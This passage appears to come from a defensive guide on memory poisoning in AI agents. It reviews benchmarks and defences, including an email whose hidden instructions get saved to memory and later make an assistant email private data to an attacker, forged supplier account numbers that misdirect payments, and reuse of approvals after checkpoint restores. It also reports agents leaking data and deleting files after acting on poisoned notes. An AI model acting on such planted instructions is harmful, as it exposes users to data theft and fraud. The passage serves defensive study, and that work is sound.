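People stop reading prompts if there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on a "YOLO mode" to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't explain the effect of the action. For example, it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

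An agent can ask the user fewer questions if it saves the answers. In Motwani's runs without an attacker, the agent needed 15 legitimate facts from outside documents in 105 requests that had a known right answer. Each fact required one exchange with the user, so 14% of requests caused an interruption. The harness then saved the answer as the user's own, so the number of exchanges grew with the number of new facts rather than the number of requests.

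Another option is for the user to approve a source before the agent uses it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes an email with ten tasks. If the user approves the email once, the agent can carry out all ten. If the agent reads it without approval, the user has to approve each of the ten actions. Prudentia, the paper's agent, chooses between these two approaches. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES.

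That count comes from harmless tasks and assumes that a person would approve every necessary action. Approving a whole email also raises the trust level of any attack inside it. If the tenth task was to change a supplier's account, the user would have approved the change without being asked about it separately. Approving a source is safer when it is a short document that the user has read in full, but payees should still need their own check.

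### One action, two sources or a standing permission

The ways of authorising an action differ in what a mistake allows:

| Authorisation | What it covers | When a person has to act | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action, as in TMA-NM | One call with a given value and amount | Each time an action depends on an unconfirmed outside value | A mistaken approval for each theft |
| Exact value for a tool, as in PerMIT | Later calls to that tool with the same value | Once for each value and tool | One mistaken approval, which later calls can reuse |
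| Two independent trusted sources | A value on which both sources agree | Only if they don't both confirm it | Control of both sources |
| Standing permission, as in ClawMMU | A recurring action, such as monthly rent | When granting it, and whenever untrusted content is in the context | A permission that is too broad, or a false value that someone has already approved |

Checking two sources protects against a tired reviewer, but it helps least when a supplier has just changed banks, because the company's register still has the old number and can't be used to verify the new one. If a clerk updates the register from the forged invoice, the register will contain the attacker's number, so it is no longer an independent source.

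Standing permissions avoid repeated questions, but people may still choose to be asked. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group approved actions one at a time. Another first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This second group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

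After adjustment, the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group asked to approve each action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, 133 did so because a person approved them at the time. People with rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan's study didn't test attacks on memory, and some of the people with rules joined after random assignment had ended. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will make people more careful.

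ClawMMU applies a standing permission only if no untrusted content entered the context that proposed the action. Otherwise, the owner has to approve the exact call. A builder can therefore keep a monthly payment automatic by running it in a session that loads no notes from the web.

The employee should approve a new account number separately from any payment, as a change to the supplier record, after the usual phone call to the supplier. That way, pressure to pay an overdue invoice is less likely to make the employee approve the change before the call.

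## Weighing protection against lost usefulness

Every defence described so far blocks some legitimate work along with attacks. To choose between them, a builder needs to know how many attacks each one stops and which tasks it prevents the agent from doing. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) measured both on one simulated email assistant in *Trojan Hippo Bench*.

### The attack on an email assistant

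The assistant can read and search an inbox and send, reply to and forward messages. The attacker sends it one email containing hidden instructions. When the user asks the assistant to go through the inbox, it saves those instructions to memory. Many sessions later, the user mentions something private, such as their income in a question about a tax return, and the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker. The attack counts as successful only if that email contains all the personal information in the message. The private messages cover finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity.

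The assistant has the same tools and permissions in both sessions, but the data is more sensitive in the second. It could have emailed the attacker as soon as it read the malicious message, but it had nothing valuable to send yet. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure escalation in the strict sense, although its defences block the same writes, loads and actions that an escalation path needs.

Das and colleagues tried four types of memory:

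- **Explicit list:** the assistant saves facts with a memory tool, and the harness loads the whole list every time.
- **Mem0:** a separate model extracts short facts from each exchange, and the harness loads the ten most relevant.
- **RAG (retrieval-augmented generation):** the harness cuts past conversations into pieces of 512 characters and loads the eight closest to the user's message.
- **Sliding window:** the harness keeps the full conversation history and drops the oldest text when the context is full.

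The attack emails came from OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolutionary search. In each round, a model writes eight variations on promising emails, and the benchmark tries each one on a fresh copy of the assistant. Another model scores the result from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. The search stops at a perfect score or after 40 rounds. It runs separately for each topic, memory type and defence, so the attacker adapts to the defence.

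The researchers then test the best email for each topic on four new cases with different names and wording, running each case three times. Each success rate is based on 60 trials.

### Four memory defences

Each defence follows a simple rule:

- **User-prompt-only** saves the user's own messages and discards the assistant's replies, which may repeat text from an email.
- **No-untrusted-write** saves nothing for the rest of a session once the assistant has read the inbox.
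- **Limit-memory-length** cuts each stored memory to 80 characters, so that the attacker's trigger and instruction are less likely to stay together.
- **Provable policy** labels everything the assistant saves after reading the inbox as tainted, and blocks sending in any session that reads the inbox or loads a tainted memory.

No-untrusted-write effectively makes memory read-only once the assistant reads untrusted content. The provable policy combines a provenance label with a very strict action gate. The table shows attack success rates after 100 harmless sessions, first for Gemini 3.1 Pro and then for GPT-5-mini.

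| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | RAG | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 15% | 80% / 85% | 85% / 80% | 100% / 60% |
| User-prompt-only | Not applicable | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| No-untrusted-write | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Limit-memory-length | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 30% / 15% | Not applicable |
| Provable policy | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

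The researchers tested GPT-5 with the emails evolved against GPT-5-mini, because evolving new ones against GPT-5 would have cost too much. Without a defence, the emails still succeeded in 70% of trials with RAG and 35% with the sliding window, but only 5% with the explicit list and none with Mem0. Emails evolved against GPT-5 itself would probably succeed more often.

Small differences in the table mean little, because shuffling the harmless sessions in 20 undefended runs gave the success rate a standard deviation of 43 percentage points with RAG and 33 with the sliding window. The zeros are also less certain than they would be with 60 independent trials, because the repeated runs share the same 20 cases. Counting each case once gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on the success rate, and even those cases aren't fully independent, because they share five attack emails.

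The user-prompt-only setting should keep all email text out of memory, yet some attacks on Gemini still succeeded. Gemini also leaked data in 5% of trials without memory, so a few of the successful attacks may not have depended on memory.

Limiting memory length is the weakest of the four because an attacker can write a shorter instruction. It would not protect the purchasing agent, since a supplier's name and a false account number fit into 80 characters.

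A short proof by contradiction shows that the provable policy blocks the attack. Suppose the attack succeeds, so the assistant sends the email in a later session. The harness allows sending only if that session is untainted. But the session must have loaded the attacker's memory, which is tainted because the assistant wrote it after reading the inbox, and loading it taints the session. The proof assumes that the taint label always stays with the text, so it doesn't cover laundering.

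### Which jobs each defence breaks

Das and colleagues measured usefulness on seven kinds of task, without an attack:

| Task | Defence that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Recall facts the user gave | None |
| Recall such facts after about a million tokens of other text | None |
| Recall the assistant's own earlier suggestions | User-prompt-only |
| Recall something from a session that read the inbox | No-untrusted-write |
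| Reply to an email with content the user supplies | Provable policy |
| Reply using facts saved in a session that read the inbox | No-untrusted-write and provable policy |
| Reply by combining the inbox with facts from an earlier session | None reported |

Limit-memory-length isn't in the table because it causes smaller losses across many tasks. The last row is puzzling because a session that reads the inbox can't send under the provable policy, so this task should fail too. The reported loss of usefulness under that policy may therefore be too low.

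With RAG and no defence, Gemini completed 99% of tasks on average. The average fell to 89% with user-prompt-only or limit-memory-length, and to 71% with no-untrusted-write or the provable policy. An assistant would average 71% if it failed every task in two of the seven kinds and completed every task in the other five.

To expose such gaps, the researchers also report the harmonic mean. If *u*<sub>i</sub> is the completion rate for task *i*, this is

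*H* = 7 / (1/*u*<sub>1</sub> + … + 1/*u*<sub>7</sub>)

and *H* counts as zero if any rate is zero. No-untrusted-write and the provable policy both score zero with RAG on this measure, even though most tasks still work.

Neither mean shows what a particular user loses. For that, a builder can weight each completion rate by *w*<sub>i</sub>, the share of requests that are of that kind:

*U* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>7</sub>*u*<sub>7</sub>

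With RAG, no-untrusted-write breaks two kinds of request, and the usefulness a user loses is roughly proportional to how often they make them. If 40% of their requests are of those kinds, they lose about 40% of the assistant's usefulness. Das and colleagues tested three invented mixes of tasks, because nobody has published data on what people ask such assistants to do. No-untrusted-write came out best for users who mostly recall facts, and user-prompt-only came out best for users who mostly handle email.

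### Screening the content instead

An alternative is to let sessions write and load memories freely, and look for any that seem malicious. Most honest work can then continue, but malicious memories are hard to detect when their text is plausible. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tried caught them less than half the time.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, try to get around this by comparing related memories instead of judging each one alone. Their defence works as follows:

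1. The harness loads several memories related to the request, four in the main tests.
2. The model reasons from each memory separately towards an action.
3. The harness compares these lines of reasoning and drops any memory whose reasoning differs too much from the rest.
4. It stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". If a later plan resembles a lesson, the agent has to revise the plan.

If three notes on a supplier lead to the old bank account and one leads to a new account, A-MemGuard should reject the new account, but it would probably also reject a genuine change of bank. With a new supplier, the attacker's note may be the only one, so A-MemGuard would have nothing to compare it with.

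Wei and colleagues report cutting attack success by more than 95%, but that figure describes an early stage of the attack. On an agent that handles medical records, success at the retrieval stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less, while end-to-end success fell from 100% to 36% in two configurations and to 13% and 6% in two others. The improvement was smaller on a question-answering agent, in one case from 48% to 43%. The change in accuracy on harmless medical-records tasks ranged from a gain of 1.3 percentage points to a loss of 11.7. The tests used GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, both now old.

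A-MemGuard relies on the assumption that most memories are legitimate. In one configuration, loading eight memories instead of four cut the attack's end-to-end success rate from 36% to 4%, presumably because legitimate memories outnumbered poisoned ones by more. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that reverses this majority by flooding the store with consistent forged entries.

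A-MemGuard gave much less protection in an outside test. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, adapted it to their own benchmark, which corrupts the way an agent forms memories. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average attack success fell only from 58.8% to 50.6%, and the agent got 2.4% of the queries it had previously answered correctly with clean memory wrong. Most of the improvement was against attacks that change the order in which the agent processes its experiences. A-MemGuard made no difference against false content written directly into memory. The adaptation may have weakened it, and several of these attacks differ from those it was built for, but directly written false content is close to the purchasing case.

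OWASP's Agent Memory Guard relies mainly on fixed rules. It checks every read and write between the agent and its memory store. According to OWASP, its detectors look for injection phrases, secrets, unusual sizes, rapid changes and edits to protected entries. The guard then allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the content according to a policy file.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports a test with 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples. The guard caught 37 attacks and flagged no harmless samples, with a median delay of 59 microseconds. Two of the misses were access tokens slightly longer than the pattern covered, and the third was a large block of data just under the size limit. With only 15 harmless samples, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 18%. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, picked the attacks by hand and acknowledges that encoding or splitting up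 a secret can get it past the pattern matching. The project planned tests with attackers who know the rules.

The guard's protected entries are more useful against the supplier attack. If the account number has its own protected entry, the guard can reject any change to it without judging whether the new number looks suspicious. This only restricts writes to that entry, so the guard won't catch the new number in an ordinary note.

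### What screening costs on an ordinary day

Nearly everything a memory filter checks is harmless. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four simplified defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks. A filter that checked each message before saving it blocked 0.4% of messages. A filter that checked each memory when it was loaded dropped 2.2% of memories, but because each question loaded ten memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one.

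In a blind review of 50 dropped memories, only two had been dropped for good reason. Another 26 were relevant to the question, though dropping them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. All four defences together used 4.5% more tokens, and neither filter caused a detectable loss of accuracy. A filter can therefore drop relevant memories without a noticeable effect on accuracy. In a payments session, the missing memory could be a note that an invoice is in dispute.

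Bhowmik suggests giving the loading filter the question and the message each memory came from, but hasn't tested this. The study's provenance check never triggered because every message counted as the user's own. The study therefore provides no evidence about how much provenance labels reduce usefulness when an agent reads outside content.

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a wider evaluation of memory systems, found that policies on saving memories and policies on loading them both improved resistance to poisoning. The loading policies also reduced inappropriate disclosure of private information, but made the agent less helpful.

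### The four approaches compared

| | Read-only memory | Separate stores | Provenance labels with an action gate | Content screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage it interrupts | Write step | Load step | Action | Write step, load step or both |
| What it must trust | File permissions and a complete list of writers | Access rules and a complete list of shared channels | The harness's labels, the markings on each tool's arguments, and whoever approves exceptions | A detector's judgement, or an honest majority of memories |
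| What passes through | Old poison, and text from other writers | Text carried by shared files, mailboxes or people | False values that someone approves, and influence on the plan if the gate checks only values | Plausible false facts, and attacks reworded to avoid detection |
| Work it prevents | Learning during sessions that read untrusted content | Using outside facts in privileged sessions | Acting automatically on outside facts | Little by design, but it can hide useful memories |
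| Strength of evidence | Moderate: a close equivalent held attacks to 0–5% on one email assistant | Moderate: good results in small tests, some of which relied on a model to guard the boundary | Strong for gates given correct labels, weak for labelling in real harnesses | Weak against plausible facts, and mixed elsewhere |

One experiment supporting separate stores removed the agent's tool for recalling memories. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports that all attacks then failed on eight of nine models. The ninth, QwQ-32B, retrieved the information by another route, and every attack on it succeeded. Blocking the load step works well if the builder has found every route, but missing even one can remove all the protection.

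Content screening is the only approach in the table that doesn't require knowing where a memory came from, so it is useful for an old store whose notes have no origin labels. For a new agent, it is better as an extra layer than as the main defence.

### A browsing assistant that never acts

Suppose an assistant reads web pages, answers questions and remembers its user's interests, and no other agent loads its notes. It should have its own writable store, which the user can read and edit. Nearly all its sessions read the web, so making memory read-only in those sessions would remove most of its benefit. The assistant also doesn't make payments or deploy anything, so a gate on those actions would have nothing to block.

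Poisoned notes could still bias the agent's answers, so the harness should show the source of any remembered claim next to an answer that relies on it. A lightweight content filter might also catch some crude attacks.

The assistant could also leak private data. Das and colleagues say their attack needs persistent memory, a tool that reads untrusted content and a tool that sends data out. A browsing tool can do both the reading and the sending, as in Unit 42's attack on a travel assistant. The harness should therefore load only addresses that the user typed or a search returned, and never one that the model composed, even for an image.

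If an inventory shows that a session with wider permissions has started to load the assistant's notes, the builder should change this choice and move the notes that session needs into a separate, reviewed store.

### A coding agent that reads public issues and can deploy

Anyone can write a public issue, so a session that reads issues shouldn't also deploy code. If it did, an attacker could use an issue to attack deployment directly, without going through memory. The builder should split the work between two sessions. The issue session reads reports and proposes changes on its own branch, with read-only access to the project's memory and instruction files. The deployment session loads only reviewed files, and a gate outside the model deploys only the exact version of the code that a person approved.

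Making memory read-only sacrifices less usefulness here than it would for most agents, because software teams already review changes to their code. If the agent finds something worth keeping during the issue session, it can propose an edit to the project's instructions, which a person can review like any other change. Labels would be harder to maintain, since text from an issue can pass through source files, commit messages and build logs.

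Content screening is a poor main defence because a dangerous note can look like ordinary advice. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored claim that routine clean-up means clearing the whole workspace. When the agent is later told to remove only temporary files, it deletes project files too. In a deployment session, the same kind of note could cause an agent cleaning up old releases to delete more than it should.

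The builder should track how often the issue session repeats a mistake that a note would have prevented. If those repeats take more staff time than reviewing notes would, the session should get a second, writable store whose notes wait for approval. The deployment session still shouldn't load that store.

### The browsing, drafting and payments system

This system should rely mainly on separate stores, with drafting split in two as described earlier, and use an action gate as a backup. The short form with fixed fields carries delivery dates and invoice amounts between the stores, and the gate accepts a payee only from the supplier record.

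A payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, and the payments session needs only a few facts from the web, most of which fit in a form. Separate stores also don't depend on a label being preserved in both the browsing note and the handbook. If the builder has missed a path between the stores, the gate should still reject the attacker's account number. The drawbacks are some repeated work and the loss of details that the form leaves out.

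The builder should track how often staff have to hold or correct a payment because of such a detail, for example an order that arrived in two parts. If this happens often and new form fields don't fix it, the builder could let Payments load labelled notes from a shared store, once a test across all three sessions confirms that the labels survive every summary. The gate would then have to check the decision to pay as well as the payee, and the account number should still come only from the supplier record.

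## Removing poisoned memory and everything derived from it

Suppose a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice, and the company discovers that its purchasing agent sent the money to someone else's account. The false account number is still in memory, so the next payment could go the same way. Someone should call the bank immediately. The operator should then work through these steps in order:

1. Stop every privileged session that can load the store, and start no new ones with it attached.
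2. Copy the store, its version history, the session logs and the checkpoints to a place the agent can't write to.
3. Find the first bad write and the session that made it.
4. Trace everything the agent derived from that write or from the same source.
5. Restore or rebuild the affected memories, and close the path the text took.
6. Rerun the two-session test on the repaired store.
7. Review every action by a session that loaded an affected memory.

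The operator should copy the memory store before cleaning it, because deleting entries first can destroy the evidence of what else the attacker changed. The operator also has to close the path that let the false number in before reopening the store, because the supplier's page may still show that number and the next browsing session would save it again.

### Why deleting the original note is not enough

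Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of a user who tells an agent a door code. The agent copies the code into a fact and a summary of the day, then uses the summary to write a profile. Deleting the user's message doesn't delete the fact, the summary or the profile. In one experiment, a small model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets word for word into memories it derived. The researchers also found that Mem0 version 2.2.1 keeps the text of a deleted memory in its history table. They were studying privacy, but a false account number can spread the same way.

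In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced source material in six existing memory systems and let each one update itself. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed available to the agent. Such leftovers cause errors. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), an agent answered 9.3% of questions wrongly when researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion drawn from it, and 0.4% when they also removed the conclusion.

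Asking the agent to forget is unreliable too. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) describes some memory systems that can't delete anything they have stored and others that can delete only the notes a search returns.

A planted belief, such as that a supplier is unusually reliable, is harder to remove than an account number, whose digits usually survive a summary and can be searched for. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested secrets that a reader could infer from several ordinary records. They deleted the direct statement and ten more conversation turns chosen by a model, but a reader given the remaining evidence could still recover 39–76% of the secrets.

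### Deletion, rollback and revocation on one example

Suppose the browsing session opened the altered page on 3 March. It saved the false number in an account note and in a delivery note that also listed the supplier's real delivery days. On 4 March, in a separate session, staff told the agent that one invoice was in dispute. On 5 March, a drafting session wrote a payment procedure from the account note and an older staff note about purchase orders. On 6 March, the harness saved a checkpoint (a snapshot from which it can resume a session) with the procedure in its context.

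The operator could delete the account note, roll every store back to 2 March, or revoke the web page and everything that came from it:

| Item | Delete the account note | Roll back to 2 March | Revoke by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account note | Removed | Removed | Withdrawn |
| Delivery note | Stays, with the false number | Removed, with the delivery days | Withdrawn, with the delivery days |
| Payment procedure | Stays, with the false number | Removed | Withdrawn |
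| Checkpoint | Still usable | Still usable | Remains on disk, but its copy fails a check on restore |
| Staff note on purchase orders, 1 March | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Staff note on the disputed invoice, 4 March | Kept | Lost | Kept |

Deletion keeps every good memory but removes only one of the four copies. Rollback misses the checkpoint, which is outside the stores, and erases the note about the dispute, so the agent might pay an invoice it should hold. Rollback also erases more notes the longer the false number goes unused, so after six months the company would lose six months of notes.

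Revocation by origin works best here, but only because the harness recorded the right origins. If staff had mentioned the dispute in a session that had already loaded the account note, a harness that counts everything in the context as a source would withdraw the dispute note too.

Ameur and colleagues measured this cost. If the operator revokes a random share *p* of conversation turns, a memory written from *f* turns survives with probability of about

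(1 − *p*)<sup>*f*</sup>

With *p* at 1%, a memory written from four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, and one written from 130 turns has a 27% chance. The experimental results were close to this: revoking 1% of turns erased 3.8% of memories written from four-turn passages and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions and earlier summaries. A builder can therefore make a later clean-up erase a much smaller share of memories by having the agent write them from short passages. Asking the model to rewrite the lost memories from the surviving turns restored the quality of its answers.

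Their own system, Linera, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources. Destroying one source's key makes every memory derived from that source unreadable, even in a backup. In tests with the largest model, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none after Linera's. An operator investigating a theft should wait before using a system like this, because it would also destroy the evidence.

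### Finding the first bad write

Claude Managed Agents saves each change to a memory as a version that nobody can edit. The operator can look for the earliest version containing the false number, then use the session logs to find the page it came from. The logs also show which later sessions opened the memory. A version records a change but not the memories that influenced it, so the operator has to infer those from what the session read.

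Anthropic may delete versions after 30 days, although it always keeps recent ones. A note unchanged since March may still have its full history in June, but a handbook that the agent rewrites daily may not. An operator who expects attacks to lie dormant for more than 30 days should export versions regularly.

Deleting a memory leaves its versions available, but deleting the whole store destroys them. Redacting an old version removes its text but keeps the record of who changed it and when. Both store deletion and redaction should therefore wait until the investigation ends.

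There is no restore command, so to roll a store back to a chosen date, the operator has to retrieve the old version of each memory, write its text back, and delete any memories the agent created after that date. Archiving a store, which can't be undone, makes it read-only and stops new sessions from attaching it. The operator should still end any running session that already has the store attached.

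Sometimes the logs aren't enough to identify the bad memory. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) finds it by repeating the harmful request without each loaded memory in turn. A memory's influence is the harm in the original run minus the harm in the run without it. MemAudit combines this measure with a score for memories that contradict similar ones, then removes the highest-ranked memories. Attack success fell from 50–83% to zero in five of six settings, and from 70% to 10% in the other. Removing the same number of memories at random made little difference.

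This method could miss the false account number. The account note and the delivery note both contain it, so if the operator removes only one, the number remains in the other, and each note may appear to have no influence. The operator should therefore try removing related notes together, and should run every repeat against a fake bank.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing good ones. That might help with an old memory store of unknown origin, but it is too weak for a stored payee because, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out, the right search can still retrieve a faded memory.

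### Revocation counters in ClawMMU

Copies in caches, search indexes and checkpoints are hard to find and delete. ClawMMU, the design by Hu and colleagues, leaves them in place and checks them on use. Every source has a revocation counter that starts at zero and rises by one when the owner revokes or corrects the source. When the agent derives a memory *m*, the harness saves the current counter of every direct and indirect source with it. If *r*<sub>m</sub>(*s*) is the saved counter for source *s* and *c*(*s*) is the current one, the memory's label is valid only if

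*r*<sub>m</sub>(*s*) = *c*(*s*) for every source *s*

In the example, four items have a saved counter of 0 for the supplier's page: the two notes, the procedure and the checkpoint's copy of the procedure. Revoking the page raises its counter to 1, so all four fail the check. The harness keeps the current counters outside checkpoints because restoring the checkpoint of 6 March would otherwise set the page's counter back to 0 and make the procedure valid again.

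When a memory fails the check, the harness relabels it as if it were new content and still rejects any payee that traces to the revoked page. ClawMMU, including these counters, is only a design so far.

Merely marking a memory as revoked gives much less protection. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a withdrawn company policy and its replacement. Graphiti, by default, and Mem0, with its usual filter turned off, returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one first. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the model read them reduced it to zero.

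### Commits and cascading repair in MemTX

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, treat saving a memory and accepting it as separate steps, much as a database does with a transaction. A new memory starts as tentative. Before committing it, MemTX checks four things:

- The writer is confident enough, or the source has enough authority.
- The memory hasn't expired.
- It doesn't conflict with a newer memory or one from a source of higher authority.
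- None of its ancestors is awaiting revocation.

A web page's account number should therefore lose to one from the finance department, though a new supplier's false number would have no rival.

If the operator later revokes a committed memory, MemTX traces everything recorded as derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and quarantines summaries, profiles and index entries until someone rebuilds them. For a reversible action, it logs that a compensating action is needed, and it logs an irreversible action as harm that has already escaped.

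Unlike ClawMMU, MemTX is a working system with test results. Depending on the model, it completed 75.6–95.6% of the 90 cases written for the study, and it ranked first with four of the five models. With GPT-5.5, it was statistically tied with a rival that scored 77.8%. It completed 87.5–92.9% of 56 harder cases with four models and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-14B.

In one family of cases, an agent copied private material into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method failed all of these cases with every model, which is the most useful result for a builder. GPT-5.5 didn't declare where the material came from, so MemTX had no link to check. This is another reason for the harness, not the agent, to record sources.

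### Rebuilding affected memories

Zhao and colleagues withdraw every affected item before rebuilding any of them. A rebuilt item returns to use only after it passes a check and everything it depends on has returned. If provenance is complete, it follows from this design that no affected item remains available to the agent.

Much of the derived memory doesn't come back, though. On tool-use tasks, 22.4% of the items that seemed repairable returned after a deletion, and 45.1% after a correction. The operator should therefore enter the supplier's real account number before rebuilding, rather than just remove the false one.

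A less drastic approach is to keep an affected memory if an unaffected source also supports it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu et al., 2026) tested this on 150 cases in which someone had already identified the bad memories. The agent then answered correctly in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best rival method, and kept every good memory. But when the agent reused the repaired store, the failure recurred 26.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the rival method, which repeated more of the original work.

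A memory passes this check if at least one of its sources is unaffected. The check could therefore keep the payment procedure, including the false number, because the procedure also draws on the staff note about purchase orders. If a memory names a payee, the operator should withdraw all of it and write it again.

### Restoring a checkpoint without paying twice

Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state but doesn't reverse payments it has already made. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then calls a service that Bob controls. The service crashes the agent, and the harness restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent then pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats this as a separate payment. Duplicate payments occurred in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

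Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back an approval it has already used. Suppose a manager approves one deletion, the agent carries it out, and an employee rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent again holds an approval that appears unused. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the server checked only its signature, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

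ACRFence would keep a log of irreversible calls outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a small model would compare each new call with the log:

- If the call repeats an earlier one, the agent receives the recorded result and no second payment goes out.
- If the recipient or another important detail differs, ACRFence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work.
- If the call reuses a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent first.

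Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but haven't built the defence. The model that does the comparing could make mistakes, and an attacker could try to mislead it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) provides a similar, working repair and measures how five agent frameworks handle checkpoints.

### Reviewing what the agent has already done

The review should cover every action by a session that loaded an affected memory, including actions that don't contain the false account number. The altered page may also have caused an early payment to the right account or a change to the supplier record. The review should also check approvals. For example, PerMIT's trusted copy of an approved value would remain after the operator deleted the original note.

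### How well agents repaired themselves in MemSecBench

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows the same poisoned memory from writing to repair. Its 310 cases come from office work, daily life, and code and science. In one case, a supplier's PDF gives payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the date and could pay an obsolete account in July.

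Each case has three stages:

- **Write:** the agent meets the malicious content during a task. The case counts as poisoned if the agent saves something and the malicious meaning is still there afterwards.
- **Execute:** the agent gets an ordinary task that doesn't mention memory. The attack succeeds if the agent recalls the content, adopts it and causes a specified outside effect.
- **Forget:** the agent gets a neutral request, the same in every case, that doesn't name the bad memory. Repair succeeds only if the agent removes or neutralises the malicious meaning and keeps every required good memory.

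Execute and Forget start from separate copies of the same poisoned memory, so a successful repair can't affect the attack result. The researchers tested two harnesses with four memory systems and three models. Each cell below gives the end-to-end attack success rate, then the share of poisoned cases that the agent repaired.

| Harness and memory | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
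| OpenClaw, own files | 59.0% / 46.3% | 41.3% / 70.2% | 57.1% / 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, Mem0 | 54.8% / 35.1% | 33.9% / 65.2% | 43.5% / 86.0% |
| OpenClaw, Mem0-Graph | 53.2% / 38.8% | 33.9% / 55.7% | 41.0% / 86.7% |
| OpenClaw, A-MEM | 56.5% / 87.6% | 39.4% / 89.4% | 53.5% / 93.3% |
| Hermes, own files | 64.5% / 37.1% | 34.8% / 47.3% | 60.0% / 51.2% |
| Hermes, Mem0 | 61.6% / 31.8% | 48.7% / 60.0% | 61.0% / 62.0% |
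| Hermes, Mem0-Graph | 59.7% / 32.2% | 45.8% / 55.2% | 59.4% / 35.0% |
| Hermes, A-MEM | 55.8% / 21.2% | 41.0% / 48.9% | 46.8% / 24.0% |

On average, the malicious meaning persisted in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. Agents removed the bad memory in 86.3% of poisoned cases but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%, so a test that checked only for removal would have greatly overstated how well the repairs worked.

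No memory system was best everywhere. A-MEM had the highest repair rates with OpenClaw but, for two of the three models, the lowest with Hermes, so a builder would need to test the combination they plan to use. The researchers ran each case only once, and their judging model agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time, so small differences are unreliable. The repair rates were also measured on agents given a vague request. An operator with version history and a list of sources should be able to do better, but MemSecBench didn't test that.

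### What to record before an incident

Most of this work depends on records that nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every version of every memory, with its time and session | Finding the first bad write and rolling back |
| Everything in the context when the agent wrote a memory, including search results | Tracing derived memories and revoking by origin |
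| The memories each later session loaded | Finding the actions to review |
| Each checkpoint's contents, with revocation counters stored elsewhere | Restoring without reviving revoked text |
| Every consequential tool call, with its exact arguments, result and approval | Reviewing actions and avoiding duplicate payments |
| A supplier record that the agent can't edit | Replacing the false account number with the real one |

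The harness should store these records where no agent session can change them, and keep them for longer than an attack might plausibly lie dormant. The records will contain the attacker's text, so a model that helps the operator read them should run in a low-trust session without write access to the repaired store.
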